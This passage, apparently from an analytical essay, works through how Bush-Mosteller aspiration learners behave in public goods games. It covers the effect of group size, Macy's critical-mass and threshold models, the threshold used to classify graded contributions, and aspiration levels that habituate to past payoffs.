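(l(1 − p)/3) × [(1 − p)⁴ − 4p²(1 − p)² − 10p³(1 − p) − 3p⁴]

The square bracket is zero at p ≈ 0.262, where (1 − p)⁴ and the sum of the three terms subtracted from it are both about 0.297. The expected change is positive when p is below 0.262 and negative when p is between 0.262 and 1.

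Unlike in the two-player example, the four players' propensities no longer match after a split round, since contributors and free riders usually move by different amounts. Linearising the expected changes around the equilibrium shows that it remains stable, because small differences between players shrink, as do small deviations that all four share.

At the equilibrium, all four players contribute in about 0.5% of rounds, whereas both players cooperate in about 13% of rounds in the earlier two-player example. The comparison is only rough because each unit contributed returns 0.75 to the contributor in the two-player game but only 0.4 in the four-player game.

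The climb towards full contribution is also much harder for four players. With l = 0.5, each unanimous round closes a sixth of the distance to 1, so a group starting from 0.262 needs 11 in a row to pass 0.9. Unanimity is least likely in the middle of the climb. When everyone contributes with probability one half, two players make the same choice in half of all rounds, but four players do so in only one round out of eight. The chance of an unbroken climb is about 1 in 1.2 million, compared with 1 in 28 for the pair's climb of seven matches. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, as they did for the pair, but they still suggest that four players who learn independently are unlikely to reach full contribution through stochastic collusion.

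The repeated strengthening of a habit matters here, as results for a simpler aspiration rule show. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, studied all-or-nothing public goods games with two to eight players, where the full contribution could differ between players. One player at a time reconsiders and is more likely than not to switch if their payoff is below the aspiration level. Average cooperation did not exceed one half in any of their parameter combinations with a multiplier below the group size. Free riders earn more than contributors in such a game, so they are less likely to switch.

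Under that rule, a player who has contributed and been satisfied a hundred times is as likely to switch as one who has done so once, so full contribution never locks in. A Bush-Mosteller group, by contrast, may spend a very long time near 0.26, but each round of full contribution makes another more likely.

### Group size and the way a good is shared

Changing only the number of players, with the multiplier fixed at 1.6 and the aspiration level at 1.3, tests the effect of group size more cleanly. At any group size, each player then receives 1.6 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. The same calculation gives these equilibria.

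| Players | Return to the contributor from each unit | Propensity at the equilibrium | Chance that a round satisfies everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.015% |

In the group of eight, seven contributors earn 1.4 each, so one free rider no longer leaves them dissatisfied. More generally, n contributors among N players earn 1.6n/N each, and with A = 1.3 they are satisfied if they make up more than about 81% of the group. A hundred players could therefore settle with 82 contributors and 18 free riders. Larger groups have more such arrangements, but they are less likely to reach any of them by chance.

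The table appears to support the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups are less likely to act on their common interests. But Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, warns that a model produces a negative effect of group size whenever it divides each person's payoff by the size of the group. The public goods game does this, so adding a player dilutes what everyone else gets from the pool.

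Many real goods, such as lighthouses, cost the same however many people use them. Economists call this property jointness of supply, and Oliver points out that when it is high, collective action can be easier for larger groups.

Aspiration learners can show the same reversal. Suppose each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player whatever the group size, so the multiplier rises with the number of players. With A = 1.3, four contributors are then enough to satisfy everybody in a group of any size. In a group of eight, the equilibrium propensity falls to about 0.18 because free riders are satisfied more often, but the chance that at least four players contribute is about 4%, roughly eight times the figure for the group of four. Most of these rounds have exactly four contributors and four free riders.

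The effect of group size also varies across experiments. Oliver reports that participants in Marwell and Ames's experiments kept back about half of what they could have given, and that free riding was higher when they thought they were in larger groups. In a study by Thorn and Connolly, in which players could pay to add information to a shared database, group size made no difference. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell draw the general lesson from such cases that one has to know how contributions turn into benefits before asking what group size does.

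### Macy's model of critical mass

In his 1990 article "Learning theory and the logic of critical mass", Michael Macy gave Bush-Mosteller players a public good with an S-shaped production function, which is the rule that turns contributions into units of the good. The first contributions produce little, those in the middle produce a lot, and the last ones add little. The critical mass is the group of contributors large enough to get past the early stage, where contributions produce little.

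In critical mass theory, passing that point matters because initial contributions give later participants more reason to join, which can set off a bandwagon (Centola, 2013). Players who calculate need confidence to start, since nobody wants to contribute to a good that may never be produced. Macy's players do not calculate, so something else has to make them start contributing.

Discontent can prompt people to start contributing. Most models of collective action set the payoff from doing nothing at zero. According to Oliver, Macy instead let the starting level of provision vary, so that he could compare a group escaping collective misery with one improving an already good situation. If the starting point is bad enough, doing nothing is punishing and people experiment with contributing. In the four-player game, an aspiration level above 1 has the same effect.

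When jointness of supply is low, people who try contributing are not rewarded and do not try again, but when it is high, enough people will almost certainly try contributing in the same round at some point, by chance, to reach the critical mass.

At the threshold itself, everyone at first alternates between contributing and holding back, so in effect they share the cost. Macy's groups eventually divide into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. The free riders do better, but the contributors are so much better off than at the start that they are content to keep contributing. This division of labour is an absorbing state, meaning that the learning process does not lead a group out of it.

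The aspiration bands contain a small version of this result. Three contributors and one free rider are all content at A = 1.1, and four contributors and four free riders are all content in the group of eight with high jointness. Such a division can appear even when players begin with identical propensities, because chance decides who contributed in the rounds that went well.

Such a split would be visible in individual records but not in average contributions. Oliver contrasts Macy's finding, in which the same people contribute every time, with a model by Glance and Huberman in which groups switch between nearly everyone cooperating and nearly everyone defecting. Both kinds of group can have an average cooperation rate of 50%.

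Oliver and Marwell think highly of Macy's model but find it hard to isolate what it shows about learning. Macy did not run calculating players through the same production function, and he did not report where on the S-shaped curve his groups ended up. A good with high jointness and a production function that is steep in the middle might attract contributions from many kinds of decision-maker. Oliver and Marwell think it matters more that choices are partly random and that dissatisfaction with the status quo prompts people to act than whether players look backward or forward.

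### Chains of cooperation

Macy's 1991 article "Chains of cooperation" is about people who respond to how many others are already taking part. It builds on sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, in which each person has a participation threshold, the share of the group that must already be acting before they will join. Someone with a threshold of 0% starts unprompted, and someone at 100% never joins.

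A bridge may have a provision threshold of 50, meaning that 50 people must contribute before it can be built. Each resident also has a participation threshold, the number of others who must join before that resident will, which may be 5 for one person and 80 for another. Players who follow participation thresholds have to see how many others are taking part, unlike the Bush-Mosteller players described so far.

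Granovetter found that a tiny change in how much thresholds vary within a group could raise participation from about 6% to nearly 100%, which seemed to make crowds almost unpredictable. Oliver recalculated the example and explained the jump. Granovetter had drawn thresholds from a bell curve and set negative values to zero, so a wider spread created more people who would start unprompted. Once these people approached 5% of the group, there were enough of them to trigger those with the next lowest thresholds, and the rest followed.

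Thresholds are given in Granovetter's model, but Macy made them probabilistic and let people learn them. By Oliver's account, such a group does nothing at first because acting brings little reward. The harm from inaction then accumulates, and the members' thresholds change together until the group reaches a critical state. At that point, one person contributing at random can set off a chain of contributions. That person's act may look like the cause of the movement, although it would not have had this effect earlier.

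Independent learners need many separate choices to coincide. A chain of contributions offers a way around this problem, because one contribution makes the next more likely within the same episode. Macy also compared independent, simultaneous decisions with sequential ones and found that the results varied considerably between model specifications.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to Granovetter's puzzle in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the collective outcome more predictable. A chain of fixed thresholds can break because nobody has the next threshold in the sequence, but people who sometimes act before their threshold is met can bridge the gap.

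Social ties affect who can prompt whom to contribute. Oliver, Marwell and colleagues simulated groups of 400 in which an organiser recruits contributors through a network. Denser networks led to more collective action. When members differed in interest and resources, networks centred on a few people also helped, because an organiser was then more likely to know the few large contributors. This result depends on organisers choosing whom to approach, so it does not apply directly to learners who know only their own payoffs.

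### Provision thresholds and what experiments find

A provision threshold turns the production function into a step. Suppose the four-player pool pays nothing unless at least three people contribute, and contributors to a failed pool get nothing back. If only one or two people contribute, they earn 0 and free riders earn 1. With three or four contributors, the payoffs are as before.

For aspiration levels above 0.8, this change alters the learning but not the aspiration bands. At A = 1.3, a player who free rides on one or two contributors no longer earns a satisfying payoff, and so becomes more likely to contribute next time. This raises the equilibrium propensity from 0.26 to about 0.35, and the share of rounds in which all four players contribute from 0.5% to about 1.5%, even though the threshold also lowers the payoff from a failed contribution.

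The threshold also changes the incentives. If exactly two others contribute, a player now gets 1.2 by contributing and 1 by holding back. Flache and Macy describe two versions of this situation, using a work team that can earn a bonus. The game is a stag hunt if the target requires effort from everyone, and a game of chicken if the efforts of some members suffice. In chicken, each member would prefer to leave the work to others but will do it if the bonus would otherwise be lost.

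In their simulations of two-player versions with fast learners, mutual cooperation stabilised most readily in the stag hunt and least readily in the prisoner's dilemma. This ordering held over 1,000 runs of up to 250 rounds and fits the four-player calculation, where the step also makes full contribution easier to reach.

In the step game, any outcome with exactly three contributors is a Nash equilibrium. A contributor who stopped would earn 1 instead of 1.2, and the free rider would earn 1.6 instead of 2.2 by contributing. But at A = 1.3, the three contributors are disappointed with 1.2 and become less likely to contribute. Full contribution satisfies everyone but is not a Nash equilibrium, because any of the four could earn more by free riding.

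Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021) report in *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games* that laboratory groups usually provide the good in 30% to 70% of attempts when people can choose from many contribution levels. Groups whose contributions form a Nash equilibrium in one round usually depart from it in later rounds, so the results do not resemble a permanent division between contributors and free riders.

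That counts against Macy's absorbing state as a description of what happens within a laboratory session. It counts less clearly against aspiration learning, since learners with high aspirations, or slow learners, would also keep changing their behavior. The experiments also differ from Macy's setting because participants who can choose any amount have to agree on how to split the cost, a problem that does not arise when each person must give all or nothing.

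How individuals change their contributions is more informative. Alberti and colleagues explain these changes with learning direction theory, which holds that people tend to move towards whatever would have been best in the last round. If the group falls slightly short of the threshold, and a player would have gained by making up the difference, the theory predicts that the player will give more. A Bush-Mosteller player who contributed and was disappointed by the payoff instead becomes less inclined to contribute, however narrow the miss. When the group overshoots the threshold, learning direction theory predicts that players will give less, while a satisfied Bush-Mosteller contributor becomes more inclined to repeat the contribution.

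Alberti and colleagues found strong support for learning direction theory in data from two earlier sets of experiments. They did not test it against the Bush-Mosteller rule, but the response to near misses is hard to reconcile with players who use only their own last action and payoff. A player has to know how much the others gave and what the threshold was to see that a slightly larger contribution would have saved the project.

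## Graded contributions: the threshold that separates cooperation from defection

Most public goods experiments let people choose how much to give, which makes it unclear what a Bush-Mosteller player should learn from a good or bad round. A player who gives everything and is satisfied becomes more inclined to give everything again. But a player who gives 0.45 of the unit and is satisfied could have reason to give more next time, give less, or keep giving about 0.45.

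Ezaki and colleagues use a threshold X to classify each contribution as cooperation or defection, so the four-line rule still applies.

The drawback is that the update jumps at X. Take a player with p = 0.7 whose three partners give 0.5 on average, and let A = 0.9, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4. If the player happens to give 0.41, the payoff is 1.354, which is satisfying, and p rises to about 0.75. If the player gives 0.39, the payoff is slightly higher at 1.366, but p falls to about 0.57. Giving 0.02 less therefore lowers the next propensity by about 0.18.

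The first outcome is also odd because the player, who usually gives about 0.7, gives only 0.41, does well, and responds by giving more than before. A rule that moved p towards the contribution just made would lower p instead. Horita and colleagues avoided this problem when they fitted the Roth-Erev rule to the same game, because they gave each of the 26 possible contributions, from 0 to 25 yen, a separate score. Their Bush-Mosteller model has a single propensity, and they kept X in it.

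### How players draw their contributions

Each contribution is again drawn from a normal distribution with mean p and standard deviation 0.2, and redrawn until it falls between 0 and 1. In the simulations, each player's initial p is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Redrawing has little effect in the middle of the range, where p = 0.4 gives an average contribution of 0.41, but it has a large effect at the ends. At p = 0, half the bell curve lies below zero. Redrawing leaves only the upper half, so the average contribution is 0.2 × √(2/π), or about 0.16. By symmetry, a player at p = 1 gives about 0.84 on average. A group in which everybody has p = 0 therefore puts 16% of its money into the pool and earns about 1.10 each, and a group in which everybody has p = 1 earns about 1.50 each instead of 1.60.

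So none of the model's learners is a complete free rider or a complete contributor. If the program rounded negative draws up to 0 instead of drawing again, half the contributions at p = 0 would be exactly zero and the average would drop to 0.08. This matters because a player at p = 0 can cross X only through stray positive contributions, so they affect whether a group that gives little can recover.

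### When a payoff satisfies

A player who gives a while the others average f earns 1 − 0.6a + 1.2f. Setting this at or above the aspiration level and solving for f gives the condition for satisfaction:

f ≥ (A − 1 + 0.6a)/1.2

The table shows how much the others in a player's group must give on average. This amount rises by half a unit for each extra unit the player gives, and by about 0.083 for each 0.1 increase in the aspiration level.

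| Aspiration level | Player gives 0 | Player gives 0.4 | Player gives 0.7 | Player gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any amount | any amount | any amount | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | any amount | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | any amount | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At A = 1 the condition reduces to f ≥ a/2, so a player is satisfied as long as the others give, on average, at least half of what that player gives. A player who gives nothing is always satisfied. At A = 0.9 the condition is slightly looser. Anyone who gives up to a sixth of the unit is always satisfied, and a full contributor needs the others to average about 0.42.

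If all four players give the same amount a, each earns 1 + 0.6a. When the aspiration level A is 1 or less, this satisfies everyone, whatever the amount. At such levels, players are dissatisfied only when they give much more than the others. At A = 1.3, four equal contributors are satisfied only if each gives at least 0.5.

In the pair with an aspiration level of 2, mutual defection was disappointing and pushed both players towards cooperation. But in the graded game with A ≤ 1, mutual free riding is satisfying, as are most other rounds, so whether p rises or falls depends mainly on which side of X the player's own contribution fell.

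### What the threshold does to a group

For a player at p = 0, a random draw counts as cooperation when it exceeds X. The draw follows a half bell curve with standard deviation 0.2, so it does so with a probability of about 62% for X = 0.1, 13% for X = 0.3, 4.6% for X = 0.4 and 1.2% for X = 0.5.

With X = 0.1, a player at p = 0, the least cooperative state the model allows, still "cooperates" in most rounds. Suppose all four players are at p = 0 and A = 0.9. A player whose draw exceeds 0.1 gives about 0.23 on average and earns about 1.05, which is satisfying, so the rule counts this as successful cooperation and raises p. Smaller draws are also satisfying, but they cannot push p below 0. With β = 0.4, p is expected to rise by about 0.04 per round.

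With X = 0.4, the same group barely moves. Only one draw in 22 counts as cooperation. Such draws average about 0.47 and earn the player roughly 0.91, so the player is disappointed almost as often as satisfied. The expected rise from p = 0 is less than 0.001 per round, and low contributions that satisfy the player soon cancel any progress.

The same arithmetic works for other starting points. If all four players have the same p, one can take the average contribution above X and the average below it, calculate the stimulus each produces, and weight the resulting changes in p by how often each occurs. The last column below uses this approximation, with A = 0.9 and β = 0.4.

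| X | Draws that count as cooperation at p = 0 | Expected movement of a group with equal propensities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | upwards from any starting point |
| 0.3 | 13% | upwards, but hardly at all when p is around 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | upwards if p is above about 0.42, otherwise down to nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | upwards if p is above about 0.60, otherwise down to nearly 0 |

X is the level at which the learning rule starts to treat a contribution as cooperation. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5, without changing the game or the players' aspirations, turns a group that climbs to high contributions from any starting level into one that needs high initial contributions to avoid collapse.

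When X = 0.4, the tipping point lies between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, about 69% of contributions reach X and count as cooperation. Their average stimulus is lower than that of smaller contributions (0.14 against 0.21), but they are more than twice as frequent, so p rises by about 0.015 per round. At p = 0.3, only a third of contributions reach X. The other two thirds count as defection, which is also better rewarded, so p falls by about 0.012 per round. Raising the aspiration level to 1 moves the tipping point to about 0.46, because contributors lose 0.1 from a surplus that is already small.

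These are expected changes for players who all have the same p. They are small compared with the random variation from round to round, so a group that starts near the tipping point can end in cooperation or defection. Groups can also split. If three players have reached p = 1 and the fourth is at p = 0, the three earn about 1.23 on average and the fourth about 1.91, so all four usually earn more than the aspiration level, A = 0.9. This is the graded counterpart of three contributors and one free rider in all-or-nothing play. A lone player at p = 1 among three at p = 0 earns only about 0.69, so its p soon falls.

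### The parameter scan

Ezaki and colleagues asked whether such players look like conditional cooperators to someone who sees only their contributions. For each setting, they simulated 25,000 groups of four for 25 rounds, or about 2.5 million contributions. They then fitted a straight line to a player's contribution against the average that the other three gave in the previous round. They fitted one line to all the data, one to players who had just given at least X, and one to players who had just given less.

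A positive slope in the full data indicates conditional cooperation. Moody conditional cooperation requires a positive slope after the player's own large contribution and a negative or near-zero slope after a small one. The analysis also compares the intercepts, which show what players give when the others have just given nothing.

At A = 0.9 and β = 0.4, conditional cooperation appeared clearly for X = 0.3 and X = 0.4 but only weakly for X = 0.5. Across the wider scan, both patterns were robust when β was above about 0.2, A was at most 1, and X was between 0.1 and 0.4. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, reimplemented the model with A = 1, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4 and got similar results. Their learners gave more after the others had given more, and those who had given less than 0.4 mostly kept giving little regardless of what the group had done.

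The limit on β is the easiest to understand. Suppose a player with p = 0.6 and A = 0.9 has just contributed 0.7. If β = 0.4, the player's next p is about 0.12 higher when the others averaged 0.8 than when they averaged 0.2. If β = 0.1, the difference is only 0.03, which is hard to see against random draws with a standard deviation of 0.2. A player whose β is too low has hardly learned anything by round 25.

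The limits on X follow from the earlier worked updates, where higher contributions by the others raised the next p after a large contribution and lowered it after a small one. The slope in the full data combines these two responses. As X rises, more contributions fall below it and the negative response has more influence on the slope, which probably explains why the pattern fades at X = 0.5. With X = 0, every contribution would count as cooperation, so there would be no defections and the moody pattern would have no meaning.

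### Why the aspiration level cannot be much above 1

The limit on A is more interesting because aspirations above 1 are what helped players escape mutual defection in the earlier models. Suppose A = 1.3, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4, and take a player with p = 0.5 whose partners give only 0.2 on average. If the player gave 0.7, the payoff is 0.82 and p falls to about 0.41. If the player gave 0.1, the payoff is 1.18, which is also below A, and p rises to about 0.52. The player is therefore more inclined to give after giving little than after giving a lot, which is the opposite of what the experiments with people found.

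Ezaki and colleagues compare the two kinds of learner with two strategies from the two-player prisoner's dilemma. GRIM cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Pavlov repeats its last choice if the payoff was at least as good as that from mutual cooperation, and otherwise switches. If β is infinite, a Bush-Mosteller player follows one of these strategies, depending on its aspiration level. When mutual defection is satisfying but being exploited is not, the player follows GRIM, because once it defects it never switches back. When mutual cooperation is satisfying but mutual defection is not, the player follows Pavlov.

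The learners that resemble people are therefore noisy versions of GRIM. Theorists think more highly of Pavlov because it helps two players restore cooperation after a mistake, but it does badly against someone who never cooperates. In the public goods game with A = 1.3, a Pavlov player facing three people who give nothing earns 0.4 by giving everything, so it switches to keeping everything. That earns 1, which is still below 1.3, so it switches back, and the free riders profit every other round. With A = 0.9, the player stops giving after earning 0.4 once, because the 1 it earns by keeping everything is above 0.9.

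Ezaki and colleagues suggest that human aspirations may have evolved to give this protection, since many groups contain people who never contribute. They did not test this idea, because their simulations hold aspirations fixed. They did find that GRIM with added noise but no gradual learning fails to reproduce the patterns, so the comparison with GRIM is only partial. The size of the payoff must also matter, not only whether it meets the aspiration.

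The scan has no stated lower limit on the aspiration level A. The lowest possible payoff in this game is 0.4, so a player with A below 0.4 is satisfied by every payoff. Such a player can still show a response to the others, because larger payoffs reinforce more strongly, and p therefore rises more after a large contribution if the group was generous. But no payoff discourages the player, so where p ends up depends only on whether contributions happen to fall above or below X.

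### Two sources of the slope

A positive slope can come from players whose next contribution depends on what the group just did, or from groups whose members have drifted in the same direction over many rounds. The fitted lines pool all rounds and groups, so they include both effects.

An artificial example shows how large the second effect can be. Half of the groups consist of players stuck at p = 1, and the other half of players stuck at p = 0. No player learns or reacts to others. A line fitted to the pooled contributions still has a slope of about 0.96, because people who give a lot are in groups where others give a lot. Splitting the data at X = 0.4 by the player's own last contribution still gives a slope of about 0.80 after a large contribution and 0.21 after a small one, which looks rather like moody conditional cooperation.

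The second round gives an estimate of the direct effect alone, because the players have had one chance to learn and their starting propensities are still unrelated. With A = 0.9, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4, a rough calculation gives a slope of about 0.15 after a large contribution and about −0.1 after a small one. The signs fit the moody pattern, but the slopes are shallow. In later rounds, the group's shared history adds to these slopes.

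The simulated pattern is still a real result of the model. The players' propensities move together because each player's contributions affect the payoffs from which the others learn, and pooled data from human groups contain the same mixture. But a learner with a steep fitted line may respond only weakly to what the others did in the last round, and if an experimenter suddenly raised the others' contributions for one round, the learner would react less than the line predicts. Reshuffling the groups after every round weakens the shared history, and Horita and colleagues included such a treatment when they tested the model on people.

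### Directional learning

Many economists explain behaviour in public goods games with a different trial-and-error rule called directional learning. If a directional learner changes their contribution and then receives a large payoff, they change it again in the same direction. Like a Bush-Mosteller player, they need to know only their own past contributions and payoffs. Nax and Perc (2015) showed in *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* that directional learners can contribute more than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

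Directional learning differs from the learning direction theory that Alberti and colleagues applied to provision thresholds. Their theory requires people to know what the others gave, while a directional learner only compares what they did and earned from one round to the next.

Ezaki and colleagues simulated directional learners in the four-player game and found neither conditional cooperation nor its moody variant across a broad range of parameters. The payoff formula may explain why. If a player changes their contribution by Δa and the others' average contribution changes by Δf, the player's payoff changes by −0.6Δa + 1.2Δf. If learners treat a payoff as good when it is higher than in the previous round, a player who gave more is encouraged only if Δf is greater than half of Δa.

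The Bush-Mosteller condition at A = 1 has the same form as the directional condition, f ≥ a/2, but it applies to levels of contribution rather than changes. Suppose everyone in a group has given 0.8 for several rounds. A directional learner who tries 0.9 while the others stay at 0.8 earns 0.06 less and goes back to 0.8. The loss would be the same if the others had stayed at 0.2, so there is little reason for directional learners' contributions to follow the level of the others' contributions. A Bush-Mosteller player who gives 0.9, however, is content if the others give 0.8 but disappointed if they give 0.2.

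That is evidence against directional learning as an explanation of conditional cooperation, but the rule could still explain why contributions decline. A directional learner whose partners keep contributing the same amount always earns more by giving less. The Bush-Mosteller rule can fit the slope of conditional cooperation but get the trend over time wrong, since players with A = 0.9 and X = 0.1 are expected to drift upwards, while contributions in repeated public goods experiments, including those of Horita and colleagues, usually decline.

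### Groups with unconditional free riders

Some people in public goods experiments contribute nothing whatever the others do. Ezaki and colleagues put the share at 2.5% to 33%, depending on the experiment. They therefore mixed Bush-Mosteller learners with players who always defect, and fitted the lines again to the learners alone. The conditional and moody patterns changed little even when up to half the players always defected.

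Suppose the free riders in such a group contribute nothing and the learners all contribute the same amount a. With one free rider, each learner's three co-players contribute 2a/3 on average. This is more than a/2, so at A = 0.9 or A = 1 the satisfaction condition holds for all three learners at any common level, and they can keep contributing a lot while the fourth player takes advantage of them.

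With two free riders, each learner has only one partner who gives anything, so f = a/3. At A = 0.9, both learners are satisfied only if they give no more than 0.5 each. If both have reached p = 1 and give 0.84, they earn about 0.83, are disappointed, and begin to give less. At A = 1, they are disappointed whenever they give the same positive amount. Two learners who face two free riders therefore cannot settle at high contributions. A line fitted to their play may still slope upwards, because the others' average cannot exceed 1/3 and, within that narrow range, the learners give more after a better round than after a worse one, provided they had given at least X.

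The result helps determine whether aspiration learning could produce a slope measured in a mixed population. It does not show that cooperation survives when free riders are present.

### How much do the learners give?

The scan identifies the parameter ranges in which players respond to the others in the right way, but players do not necessarily contribute a lot within those ranges. The expected changes calculated above differ greatly there. At A = 0.9 and β = 0.4, both X = 0.1 and X = 0.4 fall inside the region that Ezaki and colleagues call robust. A group with X = 0.1 heads towards an average contribution of about 0.84 from any start, while a group with X = 0.4 that begins below the tipping point heads towards about 0.16.

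The fitted line does not show the level of contributions either. If players on average give α₂ plus α₁ times what the others gave, and contributions have settled, the group's common contribution is α₂/(1 − α₁). With a slope of 0.5, that is 0.2 for an intercept of 0.1 and 0.8 for an intercept of 0.4. Ezaki and colleagues compare the intercepts after large and small contributions, but in their article they report no average contribution for the public goods game at any setting. They do report average rates of cooperation for the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, where players have only two choices.

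Kulkarni and Brunswicker report contribution levels for one setting. As a baseline for studying whether a trained agent could make aspiration learners more generous, they ran 10,000 games in which all four players were learners with A = 1, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4. Contributions over 25 rounds totaled 36.995 on average, and 49.1% of contributions were above 0.5. The total apparently covers only three of the four players, to match the games in which the trained agent replaced the fourth. If so, the average contribution was about 0.49 per player per round.

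Few groups behaved like moderate contributors, even though the average contribution was near one half. Kulkarni and Brunswicker found that learners tended either to give more and more as the game went on or to start low and give even less, in what the paper calls "doom loops". The downward path was more common in the baseline games. One would expect this split if there were a tipping point, which the approximate calculation puts at 0.46 for these settings. First contributions were uniformly random with an average of 0.5, so many groups must have started close to it.

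The balance between the two paths may not carry over exactly to the original model. Kulkarni and Brunswicker print the update rule with p and 1 − p swapped in the two lines for contributions below X. For a satisfied low contributor with p = 0.1 and a stimulus of 0.2, the original rule lowers p to 0.08, while the printed rule lowers it to −0.08, outside the permitted range. If the simulations followed the printed rule, low contributors would have reduced their contributions faster than in the model of Ezaki and colleagues, and once they were giving very little, a disappointing round would have barely raised their contributions. It is equally possible that the swap is only a misprint in the paper. Either way, 0.49 is the average for a single combination of A, β and X, and lowering X alone from 0.4 to 0.1 would probably raise it considerably.

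## Aspirations that follow past payoffs

In the four-player game, an aspiration level of 0.9 stops a player from contributing over and over to three free riders, and one of 1.3 stops a group from settling into universal free riding. No fixed level does both, but a level that follows experience might. Game researchers usually model such a level by adding one line to the learning rule:

new A = (1 − h)A + hr

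Here r is the payoff just received and h, between 0 and 1, is the rate of habituation. The player compares the payoff with the current aspiration level before updating that level. If h = 0, the aspiration level never changes, and if h = 1, the player compares each payoff with the previous one. For values of h between 0 and 1, recent payoffs count for more than older ones. If the payoff stays the same, a player with h = 0.1 needs 22 rounds to close nine tenths of the gap between aspiration and payoff, and a player with h = 0.3 needs seven.

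### What habituation does to satisfaction

When aspirations are fixed, the aspiration bands determine which outcomes satisfy everybody. Habituation adjusts each player's aspiration toward past payoffs, so players can move between bands and end up in different ones. If three players contribute and one free rides for long enough, the contributors come to expect a payoff of 1.2 and the free rider 2.2.

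Aspirations adjust to any payoff that lasts, so it eventually stops reinforcing behaviour. This weakens lock-in. Suppose four players with A = 1.3, β = 3 and p = 0.9 all contribute round after round. If A is fixed, the stimulus stays at about 0.72, and each round cuts a player's chance of free riding by 72%. If A climbs towards their payoff of 1.6, the stimulus fades and learning stops before that chance reaches zero. At h = 0.1 it stops at a negligible two in a million or so. At h = 0.5 it stops at about 1%, so someone free rides roughly once in 25 rounds even without mistakes.

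### Two shocks to a settled group

The table shows how one unexpected choice affects a group with settled habits and β = 3. Its figures, like the other four-player figures in this section, are hand calculations from the published rule.

| Habit of the group | Aspiration | Player | Payoff | Stimulus | Next propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all contribute | 1.6 | the one who free rides | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
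| all contribute | 1.6 | the other three | 1.2 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
| all free ride | 1.0 | the one who contributes | 0.4 | −0.95 | about 0 |
| all free ride | 1.0 | the other three | 1.4 | 0.83 | about 0 |

After long universal contribution, a single free rider makes everyone likely to free ride, but this can also restore cooperation. With probability 55%, all four free ride in the next round and earn 1 each. At h = 0.1 their aspirations are still around 1.6, so they are badly disappointed, and their propensities to contribute jump to about 0.95. All four then contribute with probability 81%. In about 45% of cases, the group is back at full contribution two rounds after the shock.

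With a fixed aspiration of 1.1, the three contributors were satisfied with 1.2 and kept contributing indefinitely despite the free rider. Here they react because they have become used to earning 1.6. The recovery often fails at β = 3 because it needs everyone to react at once. In about a third of cases, exactly one of the three keeps contributing, and the free riders then earn 1.4, which disappoints them much less than 1 would.

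If one player contributes after everyone has been free riding for a long time, that player's low payoff discourages contributing, and the other three players' higher payoffs reward them for holding back. This initially entrenches free riding.

### Which pairs learn to cooperate

Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, simulated pairs of such learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Both players start with a cooperation probability of 0.5 and an aspiration level of 2.25, the average of the four payoffs. They learn by the tanh version of the rule, with habituation added. For each combination of β and h, Masuda and Nakamura averaged 100 runs of 100 or 1,000 rounds, with players taking the wrong action in 0%, 1%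 or 10% of rounds.

Pairs cooperated in most rounds when h was small and β exceeded about 2.7. A hundred rounds were enough for this cooperation to develop, and even a 10% rate of mistakes reduced it only moderately. Cooperation was much rarer when Masuda and Nakamura applied the Macy-Flache rule to the same game with moving aspirations. Under that rule, few stimuli come close to −1 or 1.

Strong reactions help because they make the players behave much like Pavlov. If one of two cooperators defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, both are disappointed, and both return to cooperation. With weak reactions, each of these steps is left to chance, and the two players fail to coordinate their moves.

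Payoffs span 5 units in this prisoner's dilemma and 1.8 in the four-player game, so a sensitivity of 2.7 in the dilemma corresponds to about 7.5 in the four-player game. With β = 7.5, the group of four recovers from a single free rider within two rounds in about 98% of cases, compared with 45% when β = 3.

Fast habituation makes it hard for two players to return to mutual cooperation after one defects. Masuda and Nakamura cite a 1999 proof by Posch, Pichler and Sigmund that mutual cooperation is difficult when β is infinite and h = 1. A cooperator who expects 3 and earns 0 lowers their aspiration level to 3(1 − h). If h is above two thirds, the new level is below the 1 that mutual defection pays, so the cooperator is content with mutual defection. Recovery requires both players to be dissatisfied with it. The four-player game does not have this problem, because the victims of one free rider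 still earn 1.2 and continue to expect more than universal free riding pays.

When habituation is very slow, cooperation depends on the starting aspiration. With β = 3, 2% mistakes and 1,000 rounds, this dependence disappeared only when h was above about 0.03. Below that, pairs that started with an aspiration between 1 and 3 cooperated and others mostly did not, much as with fixed aspirations. Masuda and Nakamura also varied the ratio of the benefit of receiving cooperation to the cost of giving it. The ratio at which pairs cooperated almost all the time barely changed for h up to about 0.25.

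### Exploiting the generous and resisting free riders

Masuda and Nakamura also matched a learner with h = 0.3 and β = 3 against players who never learn. The learner's average aspiration ended up practically equal to its average payoff against every opponent.

Against a player who always defects, the player with an adjusting aspiration level rarely cooperated and earned about 1 per round, so it avoided the weakness of fixed-aspiration Pavlov. Habituation gives the same protection in the public goods game. Suppose a player with infinite β and h = 0.1 starts with A = 1.3, contributes, and faces three permanent free riders. The player alternates between contributing, which earns 0.4, and free riding, which earns 1. These payoffs lower its aspiration level, which falls below 1 after the fourth contribution. Free riding then satisfies the player, and it stops contributing.

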